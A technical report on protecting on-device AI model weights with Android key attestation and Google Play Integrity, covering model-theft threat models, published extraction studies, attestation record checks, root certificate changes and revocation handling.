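# Device and key attestation as a condition for downloading or decrypting AI models on phones

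## What an attestation gate does and whom it must keep out

An attestation gate is a server rule that releases an AI model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has supplied a valid attestation. An attestation is a signed statement about a device, an app or a cryptographic key that a remote server can check. Developers consider such a gate when they want a model to run on the user's phone, which keeps personal data local and works offline, but do not want the user to copy the model. On Android the attestation comes from the phone's security hardware or Google's Play Integrity service, and on Apple devices it comes from a service called App Attest.

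A dictation app, for example, might have its own language model. The app in the store is small, but on first launch it downloads an encrypted 2 GiB file from an ordinary content delivery network, then asks the developer's server for the key. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. At one byte each, about 2.1 billion weights fit in 2 GiB. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) point out in *Breaking SafetyCore* that developers rely on a small set of inference engines (the programs that execute a model), most of which are open source. Most of the value is therefore in the weights, and someone with the decrypted file can usually run the model on another machine.

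The key in this exchange, called the model key, is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. With the common AES-256 cipher, it is 32 bytes long. Once the model is encrypted, the developer has to keep only those 32 bytes secret rather than the whole 2 GiB file, which can sit on a public network. A key server protects the model keys, checks attestations and releases the keys.

### What a phone can prove

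The key server receives requests over the internet, and any program on any computer can send the same bytes as the app. The request therefore has to carry a signature that only a genuine phone running the genuine app could produce. This signature has to come from a part of the phone that the operating system can neither read nor change, because whoever controls the phone can alter the app, and an attacker who controls the operating system can make it report anything.

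Most phones have such a part, the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the main processor isolated from the ordinary operating system. The TEE can create a key pair and keep the private key inside. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can still use that key through the TEE (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026, *KeyDroid*) but cannot copy it off the phone.

Some phones have a separate security chip with its own processor, memory and tamper-resistant packaging. Android's name for key storage in such a chip is StrongBox. Apple's counterpart is the Secure Enclave, an isolated security processor that holds keys apps can use but not read. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of iPhones but only 45% of Android devices had a secure chip in 2023, so a gate that required StrongBox would have excluded more than half of Android users at the time.

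These chips are also slow. Blessing and colleagues measured about three seconds for StrongBox to encrypt 1 MiB. At that rate, the dictation app's 2 GiB would take an hour and 42 minutes. StrongBox can protect a 32-byte model key, but the main processor has to decrypt the weights, which in an ordinary app end up in ordinary memory.

An isolated key reveals little about the software around it. To check that software, phones use verified boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next, from code fixed in the hardware up to the operating system. The bootloader is the stage that loads the operating system. While locked, it accepts only a system with an approved signature, but many Android makers let the owner unlock it and install any system. The hardware records whether the bootloader was locked, and the attestation can pass that record to the key server.

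A rooted phone (called jailbroken on Apple devices) is one whose user or attacker has full control of the operating system. They can gain that control by unlocking the bootloader and installing a modified system, which an unforged attestation will show. They can also exploit a bug in the official system after start-up. Verified boot has finished by then, so the attestation still shows a clean start.

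Apple's own models illustrate the gap. iOS checks a seal over its system files at start-up. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) suspended that seal on a jailbroken virtual iPhone until the next restart. They changed 16 bytes in the weights of one system model, which flipped its prediction on seven of eight test inputs. They saw no check on the weights while the system was running. A restart restored the original behaviour.

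### Four adversaries

Unlike most phone security, which protects the owner from other people, a model gate has to protect the developer from the owner. The owner can study the phone for as long as they like and buy another if it breaks. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who take the model file from attackers who watch the model run. They consider watching practical on the attacker's own phone and much harder on someone else's. Model thieves nearly always use their own phones. Four kinds of model thief matter for a gate.

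- **Someone who unpacks the app file.** This person downloads the app, opens it on a computer and searches for models and keys. They never need to run it.
- **Someone who runs a modified copy.** They change the app so that it saves the key or the decrypted weights, or they write a script that imitates the app's requests. They do not need control of the operating system.
- **A device owner with root.** The app stays untouched and would pass any check of its own code. The owner reads its memory from outside. Guyomard and colleagues note that even a model that never reaches storage has to enter the inference engine in readable form, and a privileged user can intercept it there.
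- **A funded team with hardware tools.** Their target is the isolated hardware. Blessing and colleagues point to published side-channel attacks on TEEs (which infer secrets from physical traces such as timing) and to design flaws in several phone TEEs. The best prize is an attestation key, the key that signs attestations and whose certificates lead back to the platform vendor. Whoever extracts one can sign false statements about phones that do not exist.

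### Four levels of protection

Developers protect models in roughly four ways, and each stops a different set of these people.

| Protection | Unpacks the app | Runs a modified copy | Owner with root | Hardware team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model file | Gets the model | Gets the model | Gets the model | Gets the model |
| Key inside the app | Slowed | Gets the model | Gets the model | Gets the model |
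| Key fetched with a login | Stopped | Gets the model with any valid account | Gets the model with any valid account | Gets the model with any valid account |
| Key fetched with an attestation | Stopped | Stopped, unless a passing device vouches for the copy | Stopped if the attestation reveals the root | Slowed |

Anyone who looks for an unprotected model file can get it. In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nudity in images. Without having to run anything, Guyomard and colleagues found its model among the service's downloaded files on a Pixel 6. The model was in a standard format with a recognisable marker.

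Encrypting the file and putting the key inside the app defeats a casual search, but anyone who can read the app's code can find the key. David Schmidt, Sebastian Schrittwieser and Edgar Weippl examined 10,331 Android and iOS apps and found leaked secrets on both platforms, with iOS apps more prone to them, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* (2025). Developers often removed a secret from a later version but forgot to revoke it. Cybernews found at least one embedded secret in 72% of 38,630 Android apps that advertise AI features, according to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*. These counts cover many kinds of credential, and model keys are probably a small part.

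The next step is to keep the key on a server. *Encryption and Real Time Decryption for protecting Machine Learning models* (Verma, 2021) describes such a design for Android. The app ships with an encrypted model and must present a JSON Web Token, a signed token that typically identifies a logged-in user, to fetch the key. It then decrypts the model in memory and never writes the readable version to storage. A 23.9 MB image model took under 1.8 seconds to decrypt on an eight-core phone.

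The sample code has flaws that developers should not copy. It treats a 16-character key as 256 bits, but 16 ordinary characters convert to 16 bytes, which gives 128-bit AES. It also leaves the cipher in Java's default mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data to identical ciphertext and does not detect tampering.

Even with perfect code, a login token identifies an account but not the program or phone using it. Anyone who can register can therefore make the same request from a script and keep the answer. Sending a secret over the network also does not hide it from the person holding the phone. Researchers at Wake Forest University examined 444 iOS apps with language-model features and found that 282 exposed usable credentials or access to back-end services. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* illustrates the problem with intercepted network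 traffic.

Attestation gives the key server evidence it would otherwise lack about the app and the phone. The server can refuse a modified copy of the app, which carries a different developer signature, and it can refuse a phone with an unlocked bootloader. To get the key on a rooted phone, an owner then needs a rooting method that leaves the start-up record clean, a leaked attestation key, or a relay, which is a device that passes attestation and obtains approvals for another device or program. All three exist, but they are harder to get than a user account. Attestation does not protect the weights after release. If the wrong phone passes once, its owner can read them from memory.

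### Gating the download or gating decryption

An attestation check can control either the download of the model file or the release of its decryption key. A download gate withholds the model until the phone passes. If the file is unencrypted, the gate no longer protects it once the download finishes. Verma rejects plain on-demand downloads because the owner of a rooted phone can copy the model out of the app's folder.

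A decryption gate lets anyone download the encrypted file but restricts access to the model key. This suits a 2 GiB model because the delivery network can cache one file for everybody, and the key server handles only small messages. If the app discards the key after use, the server can demand a new attestation each time the app needs it, so a phone that passed before may fail after its owner roots it.

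When every user downloads the same encrypted file, one leaked model key opens every copy, including copies that people saved in advance. Encrypting the file separately for each phone prevents this, but the developer then has to produce and serve a different 2 GiB file to each user, and the decrypted weights in memory are still the same on every phone. A developer can require attestation for both download and decryption, but the download gate adds little because anyone with one phone that passes can save the encrypted file and share it.

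### How often apps have lost their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of the problem, though its figures are now out of date. The study collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. It counted a model file as encrypted if its contents looked almost perfectly random. By that test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no protection for their models.

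The team then ran 82 of the apps that seemed to have protected models, to check whether the model appeared in memory in readable form. They triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them, or 62%, although the paper's text gives 66%. Most apps had decrypted the model correctly but failed to erase it before freeing the memory. The researchers deliberately kept their tools simple, and the sample was small and partly hand-picked, so the figure is better evidence of how easy extraction was than of the rate across all apps.

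A newer study, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), selected 403 apps that used TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for models on phones, from 63,121 Google Play apps. These apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The team extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models without breaking a cipher, while the 2020 method extracted seven. Part of the improvement came from recovering descriptive data that the older method had missed and that an extracted model needs to run.

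The two studies used different samples and methods, so the gap between their results does not show that protection collapsed. The 2020 sample came mostly from Chinese stores, where many apps used commercial face-recognition models whose vendors supplied encryption; on Google Play, 26% of apps had protected models. The 2025 study counted models instead of apps, and it searched by standard file names, which could miss encrypted files that developers had disguised. Li, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, applied the 2020 study's randomness test to a much larger collection of 56,682 AI apps and judged 0.25% of the models to be encrypted. The share depends heavily on the sample, but both studies that measured it on Google Play found that unprotected models were the norm.

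The extraction results matter more for an attestation gate than the encryption rates. Both extraction methods copy the model after the genuine app has decrypted it, so they work regardless of where the key came from. A gate helps only if it withholds the key from phones on which someone can extract the decrypted model.

### Why one extraction is enough

An attestation gate can turn away almost every attacker and still fail to protect the model, because one person who extracts the weights can post them for people who could never have done it themselves. Every copy of the file is as good as the original. A stolen password stops working when the user changes it, but extracted weights keep working because they don't depend on a server. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds grows with the number of people who try.

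When apps share a model, one theft affects all of them. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model, which checks that a camera is looking at a live person, in 81 apps. Their 18 successful extractions exposed models used by 347 apps. They estimated that stealing a model that took five engineers a year to build could save a thief about $770,000 in development costs. They also reported annual licence fees of $50,000 to $200,000 for commercial face-recognition software. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models inside a phone's TEE, puts the development costs of those models higher, in the millions.

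A leak can also help people defeat the model. With the SafetyCore weights, Guyomard and colleagues could calculate small changes to an image that made the nudity filter misjudge it. A developer who discovers a leak can issue a new model under a new key, but the old weights will still work for anyone who has them.

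## Checking an Android phone with hardware key attestation

Android key attestation gives a server a certificate for a key pair that the phone has just created. The phone's security hardware signs the certificate, which records where the private key is stored, the phone's state at startup and which app requested the key. Phones have supported key attestation since Android 7.0, and Google has required it since 8.0. Before key attestation was introduced, remote servers had no reliable way to tell whether a key was in hardware, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*.

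### From the challenge to the certificate chain

Each attestation starts at the key server and goes through five steps.

1. The dictation app asks the server for a challenge. The server sends 32 random bytes, keeps a copy and lets it expire after a minute or two.
2. The app passes the challenge to Android Keystore, the system service that manages keys for apps, and asks for a new key pair. It specifies what the key may do and whether it wants StrongBox.
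3. Keystore passes the request to KeyMint (Keymaster on older phones), the program in the TEE or StrongBox that creates and uses keys. KeyMint creates the pair.
4. KeyMint puts the public key in a certificate, adds a record that includes the challenge, and signs the certificate with an attestation key. The new pair is now an attested key.
5. The app sends the server this certificate and all the certificates above it. In this chain, each certificate's key signs the next certificate down, starting from a root certificate that belongs to Google.

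The server checks every signature, compares the root with its own copy and looks for revoked certificates. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns against running these checks on the phone, where a compromised operating system could make them pass.

The server also has to read the right certificate in the chain. If an attested key is allowed to sign data, its owner can use it to sign an extra certificate with a false record about a key that was never in hardware. Every signature in the longer chain is still valid, so Android Developers tells servers to trust only the record nearest the root, which the secure hardware produced. The server should take the public key from the same certificate.

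The record describes the phone when it created the key and doesn't show what has changed since. To check the phone again, the server has to send a new challenge and the app has to create a new key. An owner gains little by passing the check and then unlocking the bootloader, because the Android 17 compatibility rules from the Android Open Source Project require the phone to erase all user data when that happens.

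Google recommends its own verification library to developers because custom code often misses unusual cases. The introductory example in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Key Attestation Verifier* supplies an empty list of revoked certificates and makes comparing the challenge optional. A developer who copied it unchanged to protect a model would accept revoked keys and replays of old attestations.

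### Reading a record field by field

Most of the record consists of two lists of properties. The secure hardware generates or collects everything in the hardwareEnforced list, including values it receives from the bootloader. Android supplies the softwareEnforced list, so someone who controls the operating system can put anything there. A server that looks up a field by name, without checking which list holds it, can accept a value from the operating system as if it came from the secure hardware.

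Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the dictation app's server receives the invented record below. The certificate chain has already passed its checks.

| Field | Value | Who vouches for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| attestationChallenge | The 32 bytes the server sent 12 seconds ago | Secure hardware | Pass |
| attestationSecurityLevel | TrustedEnvironment | Secure hardware | Pass |
| keyMintSecurityLevel | TrustedEnvironment | Secure hardware | Pass |
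| purpose | Decrypt | Secure hardware | Pass |
| origin | Generated | Secure hardware | Pass |
| deviceLocked | True | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Pass |
| verifiedBootState | SelfSigned | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Fail |
| verifiedBootKey | A hash the server does not know | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Fail |
| osPatchLevel | 202610 | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Pass |
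| vendorPatchLevel | 20261005 | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Pass |
| bootPatchLevel | 20261005 | Bootloader, through secure hardware | Pass |
| attestationApplicationId | The right app name and signing certificate | Operating system | Matches, but proves nothing on this phone |

The server had only just generated the challenge bytes, so an older attestation record could not contain them. The server now deletes its copy of the challenge so that nobody can use the same record twice. The record also includes a creation time, but the server can rely on its own clock instead.

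**Security levels.** The attestationSecurityLevel field gives the location of the attested key, and keyMintSecurityLevel describes the KeyMint program that manages it. Each can be Software, TrustedEnvironment (the TEE) or StrongBox. The server has to check these fields because Android silently falls back to a software key when a phone has no security hardware, as Blessing and colleagues point out. A software attestation fails the root check and is easy to forge, since its signing key is in Android's public source code.

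The attested key's purpose needs to be decryption only, because the server will encrypt the model key so that only this private key can recover it. The key's origin must be "generated", meaning that the secure hardware created it. An app can also import a key. The hardware protects its copy of an imported key, but whoever supplied the key may have another copy outside the phone.

**Boot state.** This is where the phone fails. The field has four possible values:

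- Verified means that the phone checked its software at start-up against a key that the manufacturer installed.
- SelfSigned means that the phone made the same checks against a key that the owner installed.
- Unverified means that the bootloader is unlocked.
- Failed means that the software did not pass the check. The record then guarantees nothing about the other boot fields.

The owner of this phone has installed another operating system and relocked the bootloader, so deviceLocked is true. A server that checked only this field would release the model key to an operating system that the owner may have written.

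The verifiedBootKey field holds a hash of the key that the phone used for these checks. Some people have good reasons to install alternative versions of Android, and a developer who trusts one of these versions can add its key hash to a list of exceptions. A fourth boot field, verifiedBootHash, is a hash of all the data that verified boot protects. A developer could use it to allow only particular system builds, but would have to keep a list of hashes for every phone model and update.

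**Patch levels** show how recently the phone received security fixes, and a phone with an old system is easier to root after start-up. The osPatchLevel field gives a year and month, and the Android Open Source Project recommends it for judging whether a phone is up to date. The other two dates cover the manufacturer's components and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Our invented developer accepts fixes up to six months old, so October 2026 passes. On a self-signed system the date is less reliable, because whoever built the system sets it.

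**App identity.** The attestationApplicationId field contains the app's package name, its version number and a SHA-256 hash of the developer's signing certificate. If several apps share an Android user ID, the field lists them all. A modified copy of the dictation app can keep the package name, but it will have a different signing certificate and therefore a different hash. The server needs its own copy of the expected values for comparison. Android Developers' *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* gives the same advice to issuers of digital identity documents.

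The official reference describes this field as the platform's "belief" about which apps may use the key. The secure hardware signs the field but cannot check which app made the request. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) likewise states that the link between key and app is only as secure as the operating system. On a phone in the Verified state, the manufacturer's Android supplies the name, so the name is good evidence unless someone has taken over the system since start-up. On this self-signed phone, the owner's system could have supplied any name.

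The server therefore rejects the key. If verifiedBootState had been Verified, with the manufacturer's key, and the rest of the record had been the same, the server would have accepted it and could have relied on the app's identity.

Even a record that passes does not identify the phone. The record has a field for a temporary device identifier, but only system apps can request it, and it changes every 30 days, so the developer cannot use it to limit each customer to, say, three phones.

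### TEE or StrongBox

A developer has to decide whether to accept keys in the TEE or insist on StrongBox. The Android Open Source Project rates both as highly resistant to remote attacks. It rates the TEE as moderately resistant to direct hardware attacks and StrongBox as highly resistant to them.

The difference comes from StrongBox's separate processor, which must not share memory or caches with the main one. The Android Open Source Project also requires it to withstand physical penetration and glitching (disturbing a chip to cause an error that helps the attacker), and not to leak secrets through its timing, power use, heat or radio emissions. An accredited laboratory must test it. Android 17 only recommends StrongBox, and only for devices with a suitable processor. According to the rules, it will probably become a requirement later.

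Few phones offered StrongBox when Google last published measurements. Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *DROIDCCT*, tested the cryptographic functions of about 600 million Android devices between March and May 2024. They divided the devices by memory:

| Device tier | Supported StrongBox | Supported the TEE, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Premium (12 GB or more) | 8.7% | 97.1% |
| Medium | 7.2% | 99.2% |
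| Low (5 GB or less) | 0.2% | 92.7% |

These shares are far below the estimate that 45% of Android devices had a secure chip in 2023. This may be partly because a phone can have such a chip without offering StrongBox to apps. The lower figures matter more for a gate because they count what an app can use. They are also more than two years old, and support was growing. It reached 11.5% among premium and medium devices released in 2024, so a gate that required StrongBox would still have rejected about nine in ten of those devices.

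StrongBox also makes the user wait. Blessing and colleagues found that creating a key pair in StrongBox took more than nine seconds on a Pixel 8. This delay recurs with every new attestation, since each one needs a new key. A better phone does not necessarily shorten it. Moghimi and colleagues found that TEE operations ran up to 3.5 times as fast on premium devices as on cheap ones, while StrongBox operations ran at most 1.7 times as fast and were sometimes slower.

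The key pair can use RSA, which decrypts the model key directly, or ECDH, in which the phone and the server each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get a shared secret. RSA works on more phones. In the same tests, 31% of ECDH attempts failed, compared with about 0.003% of RSA decryptions. Many of the ECDH failures probably occurred because Keystore supports ECDH only from Android 12.

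The TEE is the sensible minimum for most models. StrongBox makes it harder to extract a private key from the phone but does not protect the decrypted weights in ordinary memory. Google's format for digital identity documents also accepts the TEE by default and lets the issuer ask for StrongBox, even though these documents need stronger protection against copying than most models do.

Neither level guarantees good cryptography. Moghimi and colleagues found weak RSA keys, which Google traced to a flaw it had already fixed. They also found faulty signatures from recent TEEs made by the chip company Unisoc. An attestation can correctly show that a key is in secure hardware even if that hardware generated a weak key.

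### Where the attestation key comes from

Everything in the record depends on the attestation key that signed it. Phones get this key in one of two ways.

Under the older scheme, Google sent secret attestation keys to manufacturers, who installed them on the production line. Each phone received one RSA key and one elliptic-curve key, a newer and much shorter type. Many phones shared the same keys so that websites and apps could not use a key to track an individual owner. The Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* suggested one attestation key for every 100,000 units of a model, so a model that sold a million units might have had ten.

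Sharing a factory key among many phones helps privacy but makes a leak more damaging. Anyone with a leaked keybox, the file that holds the key and its certificates, can sign a false record about any phone, real or imaginary, and the certificate chain will still be valid. If Google revokes the key, the phones of about 100,000 honest owners will fail the check too. Keyboxes have leaked, and a later section covers the forgeries people make with them.

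With Google's newer scheme, remote key provisioning, the factory no longer handles private keys. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes how each phone creates its own permanent key pair during manufacture, and the manufacturer collects only the public key and uploads it to Google. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone's secure hardware creates a supply of attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with the permanent key. Google checks the request against the public key it has on file and sends back certificates, while all the private keys stay on the phone.

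Each app receives a different attestation key, so two developers cannot compare certificates to find out whether they share a customer. Google has also limited what it can learn. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, one part of the provisioning server can identify the phone but has no access to the new certificates, while another part issues the certificates without access to the phone's identity.

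In 2022 the certificates were valid for up to two months, and by August 2026 Google was replacing the keys every 14 days. If Google learns that a phone model has a security flaw, it can stop renewing certificates for the affected phones until they install a fix. With factory keys, its only option was to revoke them. The server should check a certificate chain when it arrives and store the result, because the certificates will have expired if it checks a saved chain again a month later.

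Google's documents give different dates for when remote provisioning became compulsory. Bires announced it for Android 13, but the requirement was delayed. The Android Open Source Project requires all devices to implement it from Android 15, whereas Android Developers describes it as optional in Android 15 and as the only method for phones that launch with Android 16. Perhaps phones on Android 15 had to support the new scheme but could still carry factory keys. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2025) shows that the rules for that version dropped the suggestion of one key per 100,000 phones. Older phones with factory keys will be in use for years, and a server can identify the scheme from the certificate chain, so it should not guess from the Android version.

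### The 2026 change of root certificate

Trust in a certificate chain depends on its root, and Google began signing chains with a new root on 1 February 2026. The new root is an elliptic-curve key (ECDSA P-384), whereas the old one is an RSA key. Since 10 April, all phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root.

Phones with factory keys cannot switch to the new root, and Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* notes that they will stay on the old one indefinitely. A server needs both roots, because it now rejects most modern phones if it has only the old root and older phones if it has only the new one. The new root therefore did not disable leaked factory keys, which still lead to the old root that servers have to accept.

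Some hobby sites describe the change wrongly. For example, PUPUWEB's *is rooting dead for banking apps after the february 2026 rkp update* gives the new root as RSA-4096, which is the old root's type. A developer who looked for a second RSA root would not find one, so it is better to copy both certificates from Google's documentation.

Google has issued four certificates for the old root's RSA key, and the first expired on 24 May 2026. An older phone may still send that expired certificate at the top of its chain, so a server that requires an unexpired root from the phone may reject a genuine device. According to Android Developers, servers should check that the root contains the right public key. After that check, the server should use its own current copy of the certificate, which is valid until 2042.

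Google advises against downloading the list of trusted roots while the server is running, because anyone who could tamper with the download could add a root of their own. A person should review each change instead. The list will change again, because Google plans another root that uses ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* also includes key attestation and remote provisioning in its plans for post-quantum encryption.

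### Revoked keys and the certificate count

A valid chain may contain a key that Google no longer trusts. Google publishes a list of these keys that servers can download. Each entry has a certificate's serial number, a status of "revoked" or "suspended", and sometimes a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw. A certificate with either status is not currently valid, so the gate should refuse it.

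The server has to look up every certificate in the chain in the revocation list. Checking only the last one, which describes the attested key, is useless because Android Open Source Project rules set its serial number to 1 on every phone. Serial numbers in the list are in lowercase hexadecimal without leading zeros. A server that formats them differently will find no matches and accept every revoked key without raising an error. A test with a serial number from the real list will catch this mistake.

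The server can reuse its copy of the list for the period specified in Google's reply. If a later download fails, the developer can keep using the old copy for a limited time, after which the gate should stop releasing keys. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a revoked key working by blocking the download.

Revocation also takes time. Android Developers says that Google usually adds a leaked key to the revocation list within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if revocation would affect many phones or if it can first give those phones new keys securely. A forged attestation can pass from the time the key leaks until Google revokes it. With remote provisioning, Google can revoke one phone's key without affecting other owners, so it has less reason to wait.

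Chains from remote provisioning can also include an approximate count of the certificates Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days. Google's provisioning server supplies the count, so the phone's owner cannot change it. The count is in a separate extension on the certificate directly above the one with the attestation record. The same extension may identify the TEE or StrongBox as the key's origin, on the authority of the chip's manufacturer. This is stronger evidence for a StrongBox key than the phone maker's claim alone.

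If 20 apps on a phone use attestation and each needs a new certificate every 14 days, the phone will normally receive about 43 certificates in 30 days. The official reference suggests suspecting abuse when the count is orders of magnitude above average, which would mean thousands for this phone. A developer can calculate the average from their own users before setting a limit.

A high count could come from a phone that someone keeps resetting or uses to run a huge number of app copies. A low count is weaker evidence, because one copy of an app can use the same attestation key for many attestations until the key's certificate expires. A phone that obtains approvals for other devices may therefore have an ordinary count.

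## Checking an Android phone with Google's Play Integrity service

Play Integrity is a Google service that examines an Android phone and the app running on it, then gives the app's server a set of labels called verdicts. It replaced an earlier service called SafetyNet. Developers who use it do not have to verify certificates or interpret an attestation record themselves. On Android 13 and later, Google bases the verdicts on the same hardware key attestation that developers can check directly. On older phones, it also relies on software checks. The service requires the Google Play Store and Google Play services, the background software that connects apps to Google.

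### From the app to Google to the key server

Google's *Make a classic API request* describes the path that a request takes. For the dictation app it would go like this:

1. The app asks the key server for a challenge, and the server sends 32 random bytes.
2. The app prepares its request for the model key. The request contains the challenge, the model's name and a public key that the server will use to encrypt the model key. The app hashes all of this and passes the hash to Play Integrity.
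3. Play Integrity collects evidence on the phone and sends it to Google's servers, which return a token containing the verdicts and the hash. Google signs and encrypts the token, so the app can neither read nor change it.
4. The app sends the token and the request to the key server.
5. The key server passes the token to Google, which decrypts it, checks the signature and returns the contents.
6. The key server hashes the request itself, compares the two hashes, reads the verdicts and decides whether to release the model key.

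The hash ties the verdicts to this one request. If someone intercepts the message and substitutes their own public key, the server's hash will no longer match the one in the token. If they resend the whole message later, the server will detect that it has already used the challenge. Google's *Make a standard API request* warns that a token without a hash is bound to a phone but not to a request. Anyone who obtained such a token could attach it to their own request.

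Play Integrity has two kinds of request, classic and standard. In a classic request, the hash goes in the nonce field, which must have 16 to 500 characters. A SHA-256 hash takes up 43 characters in the required encoding. In a standard request, the hash goes in the requestHash field, which can hold up to 500 bytes.

The app can put any public key in the request, including one whose private key is in ordinary memory or on another computer. Neither the hash nor any of the verdicts shows where the private key is stored.

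### App, device and account verdicts

The **app verdict** shows whether the app's package name and signing certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. For an app from the store, the gate should accept only "recognized". A modified copy with another developer's signature gets "unrecognized", and Google returns "unevaluated" if it does not trust the phone enough to judge the app. The token also repeats the package name in the request details, but Google's *Integrity verdicts* warns that someone could spoof that copy. The server should therefore check the name, certificate hash and version number in the app verdict.

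The **device verdict** contains up to three labels showing how much Google trusts the phone. It is empty if Google finds signs of rooting or tampering, or if the app is running on an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) that fails Google's checks.

The **account verdict** shows whether the signed-in user installed or updated the app from Google Play. This is useful for a paid app but much less so for a free one, because a thief can install the genuine free app from the store. *Establishing app integrity*, a guideline from Germany's interior ministry (BMI) for the country's digital identity wallet, treats the account verdict as irrelevant to security.

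Developers can opt in to further signals. Some warn about malware or about other apps that can record the screen. These help protect the phone's owner but are of little use when the owner is the suspected thief. Two others are more relevant to a model gate.

Recent device activity shows how often the app has requested tokens on the phone in the past hour. For classic requests, the lowest of four levels means five or fewer requests, and the highest means more than 15. The dictation app needs one token per key release, so a phone at the highest level is probably obtaining approvals for other devices or programs. However, an attacker could make five requests an hour, or 120 a day, and stay at the lowest level.

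Device recall, which is still in beta, lets the developer store three yes-or-no values for a phone on Google's servers. The values remain even if the user reinstalls the app or resets the phone. A developer could use one to mark a phone involved in an earlier theft, which key attestation alone does not allow.

### What basic, device and strong mean

Google changed the meaning of its three device labels for Android 13 and later, so the key server has to check which Android version a phone is running.

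| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The phone has an attestation key that leads to Google's root, but its bootloader may be unlocked | The phone passes basic system checks, but its bootloader may be unlocked |
| Device | Hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified manufacturer's version | A genuine, certified phone, with software evidence if hardware evidence is unavailable |
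| Strong | Everything in the device level, plus security updates from the past year for all parts of the system | Hardware-backed proof of a clean start, with no rule about updates |

A phone receives every label whose conditions it meets. The basic label is too weak a condition for releasing a model because a rooted phone can get it, but it can still be useful elsewhere. The makers of the mobile game Ingress, who use Play Integrity against bots and cheats, chose in February 2025 to check only for the basic label and the Android version, according to Ingress' *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*.

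Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* puts the "strong" label on Android 12 in the same tier of trust as the "device" label on Android 13. A developer who wants hardware evidence from every phone should therefore require at least "device" on newer versions and "strong" on older ones. The German guideline instead requires "strong" on Android 13 and later but accepts "device" on Android 9 to 12, so older phones can pass on software evidence, which is easier to fake.

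To apply different rules to different Android versions, the developer has to opt in to an extra field that gives the version. Google leaves the version out if it does not trust the phone enough, and Google's sample code then stops with an error. The key server should catch this error and refuse the request.

Under the one-year update rule, a phone last updated in January 2026 could still get the strong label in December 2026, even though the fixes released since then may include one for a bug that lets the phone's owner gain root. With key attestation, the developer sees the actual patch dates and can set a shorter limit, such as the dictation app's six months.

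### The change of May 2025

*Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024) announced the newer definitions for Google Play in December 2024. New users of the service received them immediately. Existing apps could opt in before the automatic switch in May 2025 (Android Enterprise Community, *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes*).

The update rule had the largest effect. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that it reduced strong responses by about 14.5%, while the new hardware requirement for the device label reduced device responses by about 0.4%. These are averages, so an app whose users have older phones could lose more. Google also limited most optional signals on Android 13 and later, including the strong label, to apps that Google Play had installed or updated. A developer who distributes an app elsewhere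 gets only the device label, the app and account verdicts and, if enabled, the Android version.

The change also cut the number of device signals Google collects for the default verdict by about 90%, and Google says the slowest requests became up to 80% faster. A smaller set of signals built around the phone's start-up state may be worse at detecting a phone rooted after it starts up. Google still lists rooting as a reason for an empty device verdict, but it does not explain how well it detects rooting done after start-up.

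Google may still issue some device labels without hardware evidence. It says that it can use other signals to issue temporary verdicts when hardware evidence is unavailable. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, wrote that Google already requires hardware attestation for the strong label but is still phasing it in for the device label (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Attestation News*). The token does not show which evidence Google used. This is a reason to require the strong label for a valuable model on Android 13 and later, though doing so will exclude people whose phones no longer get updates.

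### Classic or standard requests

Both kinds of request return the same verdicts, but they differ in how Google produces them.

| | Classic request | Standard request |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Google makes a new assessment each time | Google reuses some earlier results and refreshes them automatically |
| Caching | Google advises against keeping verdicts for later use | Google Play keeps partial results on the phone in protected form |
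| Replay protection | The developer's server must reject used challenges | Google blanks the verdicts if a server repeatedly decrypts a token |
| Typical delay | A few seconds | A few hundred milliseconds, after a warm-up of a few seconds |
| Default quota | 10,000 requests per app per day | 10,000 requests per app per day |
| Limit for one installed copy | 5 tokens a minute | 5 warm-ups a minute, with no published limit on tokens |
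| Decryption | By Google or on the developer's server | By Google only |

A classic request suits the first release of a model key because that release is rare and valuable. The extra delay is small compared with the roughly three minutes it takes to download a 2 GiB model over a 100-megabit connection. The fresh assessment matters more than the delay, because a standard request may use results from before the owner changed something on the phone. If the app discards the key and asks for it again every time it starts, standard requests are more practical for the later releases. The server should still put a new challenge in each requestHash, because Google promises only to stop a token from being reused "many times".

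The default quota can be too small at launch. If 60,000 people install the dictation app on its first day, the quota covers one in six of them. Developers on Google Play can request a higher quota and should do so before launch.

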